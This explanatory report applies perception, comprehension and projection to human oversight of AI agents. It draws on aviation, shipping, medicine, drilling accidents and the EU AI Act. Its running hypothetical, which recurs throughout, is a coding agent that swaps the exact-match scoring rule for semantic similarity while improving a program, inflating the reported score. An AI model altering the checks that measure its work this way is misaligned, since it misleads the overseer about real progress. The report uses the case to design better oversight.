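# Perception, Comprehension and Projection as Separate Targets for Explanations in AI Oversight

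## Three questions an overseer asks about an AI

Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of what is happening, what it means for their goals, and what will happen soon. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed the idea for pilots and then applied it to air traffic control, emergency management and medicine. It also applies to AI because an overseer (a person responsible for watching an AI system and able to stop, correct or reject what it does) needs to know what the system did, why it did it, and what it will do next.

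Pilots of automated airliners were already asking for this in the late 1980s. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Earl Wiener (1989) reported on three years of work with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was an early airliner with computer screens in place of most dials. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft overall but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Wiener liked to put their difficulties as three questions, which Sarter and Woods (1993) give in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* as "what is it doing? why is it doing that? what will it do next?"

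Pilots still had these questions after gaining experience on the aircraft. Among Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the type, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 67% agreed with the first and 45% with the second. Only 135 of the 887 pilots in that survey replied, and pilots with a complaint may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general. The incidents that the respondents described are more useful, and some appear below.

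Sarter and Woods add another question: how in the world did we get into that mode? (A mode is a setting that determines how the automation behaves, such as holding an altitude or descending at a fixed speed.) Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, credit a similar four-question version to Wiener and a co-author, and note that pilots still ask such things in modern cockpits. The extra question matters because automation can change mode without a direct command. In a crash at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot put the aircraft into a mode that idled the engines and ignored the altitude limits in the flight plan, apparently without realizing it. He probably did so by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, which was one of three ways to enter that mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.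 An overseer who reads an AI agent's record afterwards asks about the past at least as often as the present, so "what is it doing" has to include "what did it do".

### Endsley's three levels

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published the most widely used definition of situation awareness in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reprints the definition, which Endsley divided into three numbered levels. Level 1 is "the perception of the elements in the environment" within a bounded time and space. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

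Perception means having the relevant facts about the present situation. Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated trip, with events chosen to test their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. When the pilots had to abandon a takeoff, 65% of them did not know that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling thrust at that moment, so they left it on.

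Comprehension is knowing what the facts mean. One 737 crew reported that their aircraft stayed level at the point where the display showed the descent would begin, even though the autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation were all on. They could see the relevant facts but not why the aircraft had stayed level. Air traffic control had earlier told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and nobody had changed the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to return it to the planned path.

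Researchers can study comprehension while holding perception constant by telling people what happened and asking them to explain it. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe did roughly this in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, with 202 airline pilots and five events in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. Between 19% and 86% of the answers were complete and correct, depending on the event. This wide range suggests that asking whether pilots "understand the automation" makes little sense without specifying which behaviour.

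Projection is knowing what comes next. In the simulated flight, only five of the twenty pilots knew when to expect the indication that go-around mode (for breaking off a landing and climbing away) was available. Pilots look at the mode display when they expect a change, rather than watching it constantly. A pilot who cannot foresee the change will probably not be looking when it comes, so a failure of projection can lead to a failure of perception.

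Projection also covers what a system *would* do if the person acted differently. Barshi and colleagues give an example from the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. Several automatic systems on this aircraft can drive the motor that trims its nose up or down. If the autopilot is trimming the nose down, a pilot who pulls back on the control column trips a switch that stops the motor. If MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) is doing it, the same pull has no effect on the motor, because the designers had the switch disabled whenever MCAS was active. The pilot may not know which system is driving the motor, and so cannot predict what pulling back will do, even though an engineer with the design in hand could.

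The pilots' questions fit Endsley's levels well, though not perfectly. In slides from 2000, SA Technologies, Endsley's company, listed both "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?" as signs that people do not understand their automation. That seems right, because a pilot who asks what the automation is doing has usually seen the aircraft do something, and may be missing either another fact or the meaning of what they have already seen.

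### What situation awareness is not

Situation awareness is easily confused with two related ideas. One is the mental model, a person's lasting understanding of how a system works. The National Academies describe situation awareness as something a person keeps updating against a background of mental models, which are more general and change more slowly. The aborted takeoff shows the difference. When the experimenters asked afterwards, 15% of the pilots who had missed that the autothrottle was in control could describe the mode settings and what the system had been doing. They had the knowledge but did not apply it when they needed it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. The pilots of the first 737 MAX flight to crash had the opposite problem. They could feel the nose going down, but they had never heard of MCAS, so their mental model did not include the cause.

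The other neighbouring concept is performance, meaning the decisions a person makes and how they turn out. Only four of the twenty pilots managed the automation entirely correctly in the aborted takeoff, and one of the four explained that he was following standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing. An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would have counted him as aware. Good performance without awareness can last a while, but it is hard to pass on to somebody else. In a more serious example, the 737 MAX captain corrected the trim after each of 21 successive MCAS activations, never said aloud that he was doing so, and then handed the controls to a first officer who did not correct it enough.

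Still, awareness and performance usually go together. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in a variety of fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance. This is good evidence that the link is real and common, but weaker evidence of how strong it is, because the count leaves out studies that looked for a link and found none. Someone evaluating explanations therefore needs to measure awareness separately from performance, for example with SAGAT, in which experimenters freeze a simulation and ask the person factual questions about it.

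### Three kinds of explanation

An explanation, in the broad sense that matters for oversight, is any information about an AI system's inputs, actions, reasons or future behaviour that somebody gives to help a person. Much of the technical literature sorts explanations by the method that produces them. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, sort them by what the person needs to know, and take their categories from Endsley's levels:

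- An explanation for perception covers *what* the system did or is doing: the inputs it received, and the decisions, outputs or actions that came out.
- An explanation for comprehension covers *why* it did that in this particular case, which might involve its goals, its constraints, or the features of the input that made the difference.
- An explanation for projection covers *what next* or *what if*: what the system will do, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for it to do something else.

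For example, a planetary rover might photograph rocks and classify them for a scientist on Earth. The photograph and the label support perception. Knowing that the label depended mostly on the rock's colour supports comprehension, and knowing what label the same rock would get in dimmer light supports projection. Reasons for a single decision help with prediction but are often not enough. Here, the scientist could know that colour mattered without knowing how much the light would have to fade before the label changed.

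The same text can belong to different levels depending on what the system is doing with it. In Sanneman and Shah's scheme, a plan that a planning system delivers as its finished output is level 1, because it is what the system produced. A plan that the system is carrying out is level 3, because it shows what the system will do next. Coding agents produce both. A user who asks for a migration plan and reads the result learns what the agent did. If the agent instead posts a to-do list and starts working through it, the list shows the user what is coming, as long as the agent sticks to it.

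The framework needs one adjustment for oversight. Sanneman and Shah tie comprehension to what an action means for the *system's* goals. Endsley's definition refers only to "meaning", which in the cockpit meant what the situation implied for the crew and the flight. An overseer is needed because an action might serve the system's goal and damage the overseer's, so comprehension here includes what the action means for both.

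The framework is a proposal about what explanations should contain, and it does not establish that people who get all three kinds oversee AI better. More explanation is not always better, because each one adds to the overseer's workload, the mental effort the task demands. Sanneman and Shah therefore also discuss how much explanation to give and how often.

### An agent that changes the metric

The rest of this report uses one example. A user has a program that answers questions and a script that scores it by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. The user asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code on its own, to improve the program. While doing this, the agent replaces exact match with semantic similarity, which counts an answer as correct if its meaning is close enough to the reference. All the existing tests pass,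 and the user sees only a higher score.

The change could be reasonable, since exact match gives no credit for "14 March" when the reference says "March 14". But a loose similarity threshold could also give credit for "15 March", which is similar but wrong. The higher score could mean that the program improved, that the new metric measures the same program more fairly, or that the new metric gives credit for wrong answers.

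For the overseer, perception would mean knowing that the agent had replaced the scoring rule. Comprehension would mean knowing why it did so and that the new score cannot be compared with the old ones. Projection would mean knowing which wrong answers the new rule will accept and whether the agent would change a metric again on a similar task.

The edit is in the trace, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, but the user has little reason to look there. The user learned once that the score counts exact matches and has relied on that as part of their mental model of the script. The agent's edit has just made it false. The National Academies describe a related shift in teams where tasks move back and forth between people and AI. Responsibilities in these teams used to be stable enough to leave in the mental model, but now people have to keep their knowledge of them up to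 date.

Research on aviation automation also applies to this case. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the automation is doing is weak. All three conditions hold for the changed metric. Woods and Sarter also found that crews mostly discovered such mismatches from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. The equivalent for our user would be a customer's complaint about a wrong answer.

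Now suppose the agent does report the change. A one-line notice that the scoring function is different would be enough for perception, but the user would have to guess the reason. If the message says that scoring is now "more robust to rewording", that may well be the true reason, but a hurried reader could accept it and still mistakenly compare this week's score with last week's. Even a user who fully understands the change may not know whether to expect another one tomorrow. An explanation can succeed at one level and fail at the next, so its designer has to specify which level it is for. That depends on what the particular overseer has to decide. Goal-directed task analysis starts from this question and lists a person's goals, the decisions they require and the information each decision needs.

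## Working out what the overseer needs to know

Debra Jones and Mica Endsley describe goal-directed task analysis in a chapter of Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005). The analyst picks one role, interviews people who do the job, and works out their goals and decisions before identifying the information they need. Sanneman and Shah recommend the same procedure for deciding what an AI system's explanations should contain.

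One of the chapter's examples is an Army operations officer, whose overall goal is to plan and execute the mission. That goal divides into three main goals (most jobs have three to six): develop a plan, run operations as they unfold, and accomplish the mission with the fewest casualties. Running operations has its own sub-goals, such as placing units well and protecting them.

Goals differ from tasks, such as filling in a report, which may disappear when the equipment changes. Pilots navigate quite differently in an automated cockpit than in an older one, but in both they need to know where the aircraft is and how far it is off course. The distinction matters for AI agents too, because their interfaces change quickly. For example, the goal of keeping a program doing what customers rely on will remain when overseers no longer have the task of reading the list of changed lines.

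The analyst then writes the decisions for each sub-goal as questions. Jones and Endsley advise against yes-or-no questions. They prefer "how will enemy courses of action affect friendly objectives?" to "Does the commander have all the information needed on enemy courses of action?" But their own chart for an Army intelligence officer includes "Can I safely deploy my assets?" Under it, the chart lists the level of risk in the area, what the enemy will probably do, the terrain, the weather and more. A question seems to be suitable if the person has to combine several facts to answer it. If a single fact would answer it, it belongs in the list of information instead.

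The analyst identifies the information last and sorts it by level. Experts tend to name raw data, such as altitude, so the analyst asks why they need it. A pilot compares altitude with the assigned altitude and with the ground below, which is comprehension. If the expert starts with something general, such as "enemy strength", the analyst asks what goes into judging it. Some items fit two levels. An air traffic controller, for example, needs to know the separation between two aircraft both now and a minute from now. Some decisions don't need all three levels. Jones and Endsley tell analysts not to worry much about this, because the levels are mainly meant to help them think about how people use the information.

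The work is slow, commonly taking three to ten interview sessions of up to two hours each, and the analyst revises the chart between sessions. A larger group of experts then checks it for gaps, and the analyst can also watch people work to check that the chart includes everything they look for. If one expert never uses an item but others do, it stays on the chart. Even so, Hoffman warns that the result can be fairly subjective. This is probably a bigger problem for AI agents than for aircraft, because few people have overseen agents for long, and they will mostly ask for information about failures they have already encountered.

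### Two people watching one rover

Sanneman and Shah's planetary rover example shows why the analysis has to start from the overseer's role. The rover is looking for water, which is more likely near certain kinds of rock. It chooses its own route and science tasks, weighing the value of each kind of rock against the time needed for driving and analysis. An engineer on Earth monitors the rover's health, a scientist monitors the science, and either can request a new action.

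The engineer and the scientist both need to know which science task comes next, which tasks are possible and what value the rover's policy assigns to each. Their other needs mostly differ. The engineer needs to know the terrain, the battery level and the planned path (perception), how much power that path and each task will use (comprehension), and how far the rover could still drive and how much charge each task would leave (projection). The scientist's other needs, described earlier, concern the rock, its label and the effect of the light.

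If the designer wrote one list for both, the scientist would have to read about battery drain to find the reason for a label, and the engineer would have to read about rock colour to find out whether the rover can get to its next stop. Writing one list for every role is a common error, partly because it looks thorough. It gives each person everything they need, but also a lot they don't, which takes up their attention.

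The example gives the lists without the decisions behind them, and adding those decisions shows that the scientist's list is incomplete. The scientist can request a new action, so the scientist has to decide what to request. A request that would drain the battery is a bad one, but nothing on the scientist's list concerns power. The designer has to choose between adding an item to the list, such as which of the possible tasks the rover has enough power for, and having the engineer check every request, though either could work.

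### The coding agent's overseer

The same steps apply to the user whose coding agent replaced exact match with semantic similarity. The role to analyze is that of the person who asked for the work and will rely on the result. A colleague who maintains the scoring script, or a manager who compares scores across teams, would need a separate analysis.

The user's overall goal is a program that answers more questions correctly. This breaks down into three main goals: improve the program, keep a score that shows whether it improved, and keep the agent's changes within what the user asked for. The second goal has two sub-goals, making sure that the score counts the right answers as correct and that this week's score is comparable with last week's. For both sub-goals, the user has to decide how much of the rise in the score comes from better answers.

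Suppose the old program scored 61% under exact match and the new program scores 72% under semantic similarity. To make this decision, the user also needs the old program's score under semantic similarity and the new program's score under exact match, which nobody has computed. A designer who started from the data the agent already has would display only the first two scores, perhaps with an upward arrow. If the old program scores 70% under semantic similarity and the new program scores 62% under exact match, then the program improved by only one or two percentage points and the changed rule accounts for the rest. Getting the missing scores takes two more runs of the script.

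The other common error is listing what the system can show instead of what the decision needs. Hoffman calls the effect an "artificial ceiling". Analysts who consider only what current technology provides never find out what else people would want to know. They should therefore write each item without mentioning a screen, a log or a file. The temptation is strong with coding agents because the trace makes it easy to list tool calls, but "tool calls" doesn't answer any question the user has.

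The table gives the results for three decisions. Accepting, asking and stopping are actions, so each row also includes the question the user has to answer before taking that action.

| Decision | Perception (level 1) | Comprehension (level 2) | Projection (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept the work.** How much of the higher score comes from better answers? | Everything the agent changed, including the scoring rule; the scores of both programs under both rules | Why the agent replaced exact match; how much of the rise comes from the new rule | Which wrong answers the new rule will count as correct |
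| **Ask a question.** What don't I know that could change my decision? | Which changes went beyond the request; what the agent assumed or left untested | Whether the agent had to make the change or chose to; what other options it had | What the agent would do differently depending on my reply |
| **Stop the agent.** What could go wrong if it carries on? | What it is doing now; which files and systems it has already altered | Whether the current step serves my goal or only raises the score | What it will do next; whether I could undo that; what state the work will be in if I stop it now |

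The rows overlap less than one might expect. A summary written to help the user decide whether to accept finished work would be almost no help in deciding whether to stop the agent, because it would not cover the next step or half-finished changes. The row for asking a question is the hardest to fill, because the user has to know roughly what is missing. An agent can help by listing its assumptions, such as "I assumed that differently worded answers should count as correct."

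### Before, during and after the agent acts

A goal-directed task analysis deliberately leaves out time. Its chart doesn't put goals in sequence or rank them, because people move between goals and priorities change with the situation. A designer therefore has to go back through the finished chart and work out when the overseer can still act on each decision.

When an agent requests approval before acting, projection matters most because the effects are still to come. The overseer needs to know what the action will change, whether they could undo it, and what the agent will do if they refuse. Many approval prompts describe only the action. If an agent asks to edit the scoring script and names only the file, a user who expects a bug fix will click yes. If the agent also explained that the edit adds a new rule and that old and new scores would no longer be comparable, the same user would have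 a reason to hesitate.

*During* a run, the overseer needs to know what the agent is doing, whether it is still on course, and what it will do next, soon enough to act. What the overseer needs to know also depends on the available controls. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) points out that ChatGPT's agent mode let users intervene only by pausing the run or taking over the browser, and they could not give the agent a new instruction midway. If stopping and restarting is the only practical remedy, the overseer mainly needs to know what the agent has already changed and what to write differently in the next prompt, and a detailed account of the agent's current reasoning would help less.

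*After* the run, perception becomes more important again, because the overseer needs a complete account of what changed and no longer has to hurry. The overseer still needs projection, but now has to predict how the work will behave, such as how the new scoring rule will treat answers that it has not yet scored. The agent has finished, so its next move matters only for the next task.

Jang and Sundar also propose when to give each kind of explanation. They would show the planned steps before execution, especially when mistakes are costly, along with how any cooperating agents will divide the work and settle disagreements. Statements of uncertainty would come during or after the run, so that users know which parts to check. Jang and Sundar argue from communication theory in a position paper and report no experiment of their own, so the proposal is a reasonable starting point that still needs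 testing. It broadly fits the analysis here, since explaining a plan is most useful while the overseer can still change it.

### What developers say they check

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides some of the first evidence on what overseers actually look at, as distinct from the needs listed in the table. The study draws on interviews of about an hour each, held in July and August 2025, with 17 people who used coding agents in their work. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 came from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to talk about confidential work.

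The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving the agent a task, they wrote standing instructions and restricted what it could do, for example by listing things it must never delete. They then planned the task with the agent, often breaking it into small pieces. They could watch it work, and they reviewed the result afterwards. The researchers note that this order partly reflects their own questions, which covered the time before, during and after a run.

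Hardly anyone watched the agent work. Most never made a point of looking at its reasoning, and the rest skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer said that redirecting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped monitoring because their tasks were small. On production software, the agent typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute per task. People have more reason and more time to watch an agent that works for hours, so this finding may well not apply to long runs.

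Review afterwards got the most discussion, and effort varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo. To save time, developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
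- They skimmed the output, the agent's stated reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before.

A developer who relies on the plan is using a projection made before the run instead of perceiving what happened during it. Relying on tests skips most of comprehension, because the developer can't learn from a test result why the agent wrote the code that way or what the change means for goals the tests don't cover.

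The changed metric could get past all four. A plan to "improve the program and re-run the evaluation" need not mention the scoring rule, and the existing tests pass. Skimming function names would not reveal the change if the agent kept the old name and changed only the function's contents. A user who has never worked with semantic similarity may well assume the agent knows best.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, and that seems right. It is better to give developers the one fact that shows whether a shortcut is safe in the case at hand than to ask them to give it up. Someone who relies on the plan needs to know where the agent departed from it, and someone who relies on tests needs to know whether the agent changed them or anything else that measures its work. One interviewee said he could ignore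 the code entirely if people reviewed the test cases and took full responsibility for them. If the agent reported "I changed how answers are scored", our user would know that this condition no longer holds.

These accounts come from interviews, and people may describe their habits as more careful, or more relaxed, than they are. Interviews with seventeen heavy users, mostly from one company, also cannot show how common each shortcut is. They are good evidence that some people who know the tools well take these shortcuts. They also show an analyst where to ask further questions, though what people check is not necessarily what they need to know, and neither shows which level people most often get wrong.

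### What Article 14 requires

Some overseers have needs that the law partly defines. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It probably does not reach a coding agent that somebody uses for ordinary software, but it will apply to many systems whose designers have to write explanations for overseers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

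- **Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation.** The understanding is a mental model. Monitoring, which includes detecting anomalies and unexpected performance, is perception.
- **Stay aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is knowledge about oneself, and it does not belong to any of the three levels.
- **Correctly interpret the output.** This is comprehension.
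- **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** This is a decision, and the article does not specify the information it needs.
- **Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.** This is an action, and again the article leaves the information open.

Projection is the vaguest of the three. No item requires the overseer to be able to predict what the system will do, although two imply some ability to predict. Recognizing "unexpected performance" requires an expectation, and deciding whether to press a stop button requires judging what will happen otherwise. Comprehension is only partly covered. The overseer has to interpret outputs correctly, which requires knowing what an output means but not why the system produced it. An overseer could correctly read a credit score of 540 as "high risk" and have no idea that a mistyped income caused it.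 Perception is the clearest, but the article does not specify which facts the overseer has to notice, and it could hardly do so for every kind of system.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set new dates for Article 14 without changing its wording. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. Article 14 does not cover products under some of those laws, now including the one on machinery, and the Commission can limit the requirement for others where product law already gives equivalent protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However,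 providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 puts most of the burden on the provider, the company that supplies the system, rather than on the deployer, the organization that uses it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, finds that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Goal-directed task analysis has a similar difficulty, because a provider that sells one system to forty employers does not know who will oversee it at each one or what that person has to decide. The provider can supply the facts any overseer would need and a way to get more. The deployer has to work out the rest by interviewing its own staff.

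## Finding the level at which awareness fails

A list of what an overseer needs to know does not show which items the overseer will miss. To find out, human-factors researchers have mostly studied accidents and near misses, using a taxonomy Endsley published in 1995 that sorts failures of situation awareness by level and then by cause. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, list the causes in the table below. The examples apply them to the coding agent that replaced exact match with semantic similarity.

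| Level | Cause | Example with the changed metric |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | Information not available | The agent's report leaves out the new scoring rule, and the user has no access to the trace |
| | Hard to detect | The new rule is on line 400 of a list of changed lines |
| | Not looked at | The summary mentions the rule in its second sentence, but the user reads only the score |
| | Misperceived | The user expects a bug fix and reads "replaced the scoring function" as "repaired the scoring function" |
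| | Forgotten | The user reads about the change on Monday and compares the scores on Friday |
| **Comprehension** | No good mental model | The user does not know what semantic similarity is |
| | Wrong mental model | The user thinks it is exact match that ignores capital letters |
| | Over-reliance on defaults | The user assumes that two scores from the same script are comparable, as they always have been |
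| **Projection** | No good mental model | The user cannot tell which wrong answers the rule will accept |
| | Over-projection of a trend | The rule scored the first thirty answers fairly, so the user expects it to keep doing so |

Comprehension and projection each also have an "other" category for lapses such as trying to hold too much in mind at once. In *The Role of Situation Awareness in Accidents of Large-scale Technological Systems*, Naderpour, Nazir and Lu use a version of this classification for chemical plants that adds two causes that can affect any level: losing track of one goal while pursuing another, and doing a task so automatically that one overlooks important cues. Someone clicking "approve" for the fortieth time that day might overlook cues in this second way.

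### Classifying an incident

*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple way to use the taxonomy. The cases came from a German system in which hospital staff anonymously report mistakes and near misses. For each report, the researchers first identified the critical action, such as giving the wrong drug or failing to do something that would have solved the problem. They then asked whether poor awareness had led to it and, if so, at which level awareness had failed.

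Suppose an investigator does the same for the changed metric. The critical action is that the user accepted the agent's work, and the new scoring rule with it. Three users could have done this for different reasons:

- The first never found out about the new rule. When the investigator asks what the score counts, she says exact matches. Her awareness failed at perception.
- The second read the agent's summary and says, correctly, that the score now counts answers with a similar meaning. But when the investigator asks how much the program improved, he says 11 points, from 61% to 72%. His awareness failed at comprehension.
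- The third ran both programs under both rules and knows that the real improvement was one or two points. She also checked thirty answers that only the new rule accepts, found them all reasonable, and kept the rule. The next set of questions is full of dates, and the rule gives credit for "15 March" when the answer is "14 March". Her awareness failed at projection.

A fourth user might know all of this and accept the work anyway because they have a demo the next morning. That may be a bad decision, but a better explanation would not have changed it, so the decision doesn't belong in the taxonomy.

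The investigator has to word the questions so that they don't reveal what the user may have missed. Asking the first user "Did you realize that the scoring rule had changed?" tells her the fact she was missing, and she may well say yes. The investigator can instead ask "What does this score count?", which doesn't mention the change.

Knowing the level at which awareness failed is often not enough to choose a remedy. Sandhåland, Oltedal and Eid (2015), in *Situation awareness in bridge operations*, used the taxonomy to study ships that hit offshore platforms in Norwegian waters. In two almost identical collisions, the crew thought they were steering by hand while the autopilot was on and overriding them. The setting was visible to anyone who looked, and one officer had checked other critical functions but not that one. On a different ship, a mishap while adjusting the automatic positioning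 system had swapped forward and backward on the joystick, and nothing on the bridge showed it. All three were failures of perception. A reminder to check the autopilot setting might have prevented the first two collisions, but the third crew needed either an indicator or a test of the joystick before approaching the platform. The ship's procedure required such a test, and the crew had skipped it.

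Another crew had the facts but misunderstood them. They knew that one propeller was disconnected from the automatic positioning system, and they planned to operate it by hand as a backup. When the ship began to drift, they used the propeller while the automatic system was still running. The system did not account for the extra force, so the ship swung round and hit the platform.

### What the incident counts show

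The best-known counts come from a 1996 study by Jones and Endsley, which applied the taxonomy to 146 incidents that pilots and air traffic controllers had voluntarily reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. About 76% of the pilots' errors were at the perception level and about 20% at the comprehension level. In 35% of all errors, the person did not attend to information that was present. Endsley and Rodgers give the figures for the 33 incidents that involved controllers. They also report results from Endsley's earlier study of major airline accidents, which found a problem with awareness in 88% of those associated with pilot error.

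Sandhåland and colleagues reviewed reports on 23 collisions, of which 21 involved human error and 18 involved a failure of awareness. Schulz's group found a failure of awareness in 163 of 200 hospital reports.

| Sample | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major airline accidents | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 76% | about 20% | about 4% |
| Controllers' voluntary reports (33 incidents) | 69% | 19% | 12% |
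| Offshore drilling (135 cases) | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Ships hitting platforms (18 collisions) | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Anaesthesia and critical care (163 reports) | 47% | 39% | 15% |

In every sample except the hospital reports, around seven in ten failures were failures of perception. The smaller percentages are based on very few cases. The controllers' figures, for example, seem to include only about nine errors of comprehension.

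Two details are especially relevant to AI. In 12 of the 18 ship collisions, the crew missed or misunderstood the state of the ship's own technical systems, such as the steering mode. The changed scoring rule is also a fact about the state of a technical system. When controllers failed to monitor something, the most common reason was distraction by another task (53%), followed by high workload (18%) and lapses of vigilance (12%). People who start an agent so that they can work on something else expose themselves to the same kind of distraction.

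The hospital reports are the exception, because failures of comprehension were nearly as common in them as failures of perception. This could be because anaesthetists have to infer a patient's condition from indirect signs, but it could also reflect how the coders judged the failures.

### An accident at more than one level

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how hard it can be to assign an accident to a single level. On 20 April 2010, the crew of this drilling rig was preparing to leave an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico temporarily, with cement at the bottom to keep oil and gas out. They tested the cement, wrongly concluded that the well was stable, and carried on. The well blew out that night and 11 people died. Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015), in *Everything was fine*, used investigation reports and court testimony to work out what the crew probably knew at each step:

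- **Around 11 a.m.** The well passed a different pressure test, so the crew had reason to expect that it would pass the next one too.
- **Around 3 p.m.** The crew held a meeting about the coming test. Nobody covered what to do if the well failed it. It is unclear whether the crew knew that the oil company's representatives were worried about fluid losses during the cementing.
- **Before the test.** The crew pumped in an unusually large volume of heavy fluid made from leftover material. They probably had little experience of how so much of it would behave.
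- **From 5 p.m.** The crew released the pressure in the well. In a sealed well it would have stayed down, but the pressure in the drill pipe climbed back to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. They then repeated the test on a second pipe into the same well, and nothing flowed out of it, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400.
- **By 8 p.m.** The crew had accepted an explanation for the mismatch, which was that heavy fluid pressing on a seal was causing the high reading. They declared the test a success.
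- **9:20 p.m.** A supervisor discussed the test by phone with his senior colleague, who heard that it had gone fine. The blowout followed within about half an hour.

The crew saw and discussed the 1,400 reading, so the decisive failure looks like comprehension. But an analyst looking for the earliest gap could call the accident a failure of perception, because the concerns about the cementing may never have reached the crew. The crew also failed at projection, since they did not foresee what the well would do next. Roberts's group coded each step separately, which is probably better when the record allows it.

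Experts can disagree even within one level. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a tower until flammable liquid escaped and ignited, killing 15 people. Naderpour and colleagues emphasize that several instruments and alarms failed, which would mean the operators lacked the information. Roberts and colleagues cite the same accident as a failure to monitor crucial indicators, such as the rising pressure in the tower. Both accounts can be true, but fixing the instruments could address the first problem, while giving operators less to watch could address the second.

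### Looking without understanding

Experiments can separate causes that look the same in an accident report. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, discusses an experiment that Mumaw published with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens in 2007. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour trip in a simulator while equipment recorded where they looked. During the cruise, the experimenters put the vertical navigation system into a mode that would keep the aircraft level when it should start to descend, and the display showed this mode.

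Only four of the twenty pilots made sure the system was in the right mode in time. Of the other sixteen, nine looked at the display when it showed the wrong mode but did nothing, and seven apparently never looked. Someone who knew only that the aircraft had failed to descend couldn't have told the sixteen cases apart, and might well have concluded that the pilots weren't monitoring the display. A more noticeable display could have helped the seven, but probably not the nine who had already looked.

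The nine pilots may not all have had a problem with comprehension. People can look straight at something while thinking about something else, and they often fail to see what they don't expect. Mumaw and Billman therefore allow that the pilots may not have registered which mode it was, or may not have known what that mode would do. The experimenters also tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes, which helps to distinguish the two possibilities. Designers of agent interfaces face the same difficulty when a log shows that a user opened the list of changes. Like an eye-tracking record, the log can't establish that the user understood the changes or even took them in.

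New information may also fail to correct a false picture. Jones and Endsley (2000), in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*, use the term "representational error" for misinterpreting information because of one's current mental model of the situation. In Jones's 1997 study of air traffic controllers, only 35% of the cues that contradicted a controller's false picture led the controller to detect that it was false. The Deepwater Horizon crew also kept a false picture, by finding a way to fit a strange reading into their belief that the well was sealed. A user who believes the score counts exact matches could do the same with a message that scoring is now "more robust to rewording", perhaps by assuming the script now ignores punctuation.

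Automation seems to make comprehension harder. Endsley and Rodgers cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) in which people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system (a program that gives advice based on experts' rules). When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low awareness. How much control they had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. If so, the damage should be mainly to comprehension, because a passive user can still see the data but has had less reason to work out what they mean.

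Not all automation has this effect. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley had thirty students play a simple game where they eliminated coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. The game involved monitoring the screen, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out, and the researchers divided this work between person and computer in ten ways. They measured awareness with SAGAT questions at all three levels, and sometimes made the automation fail for a minute.

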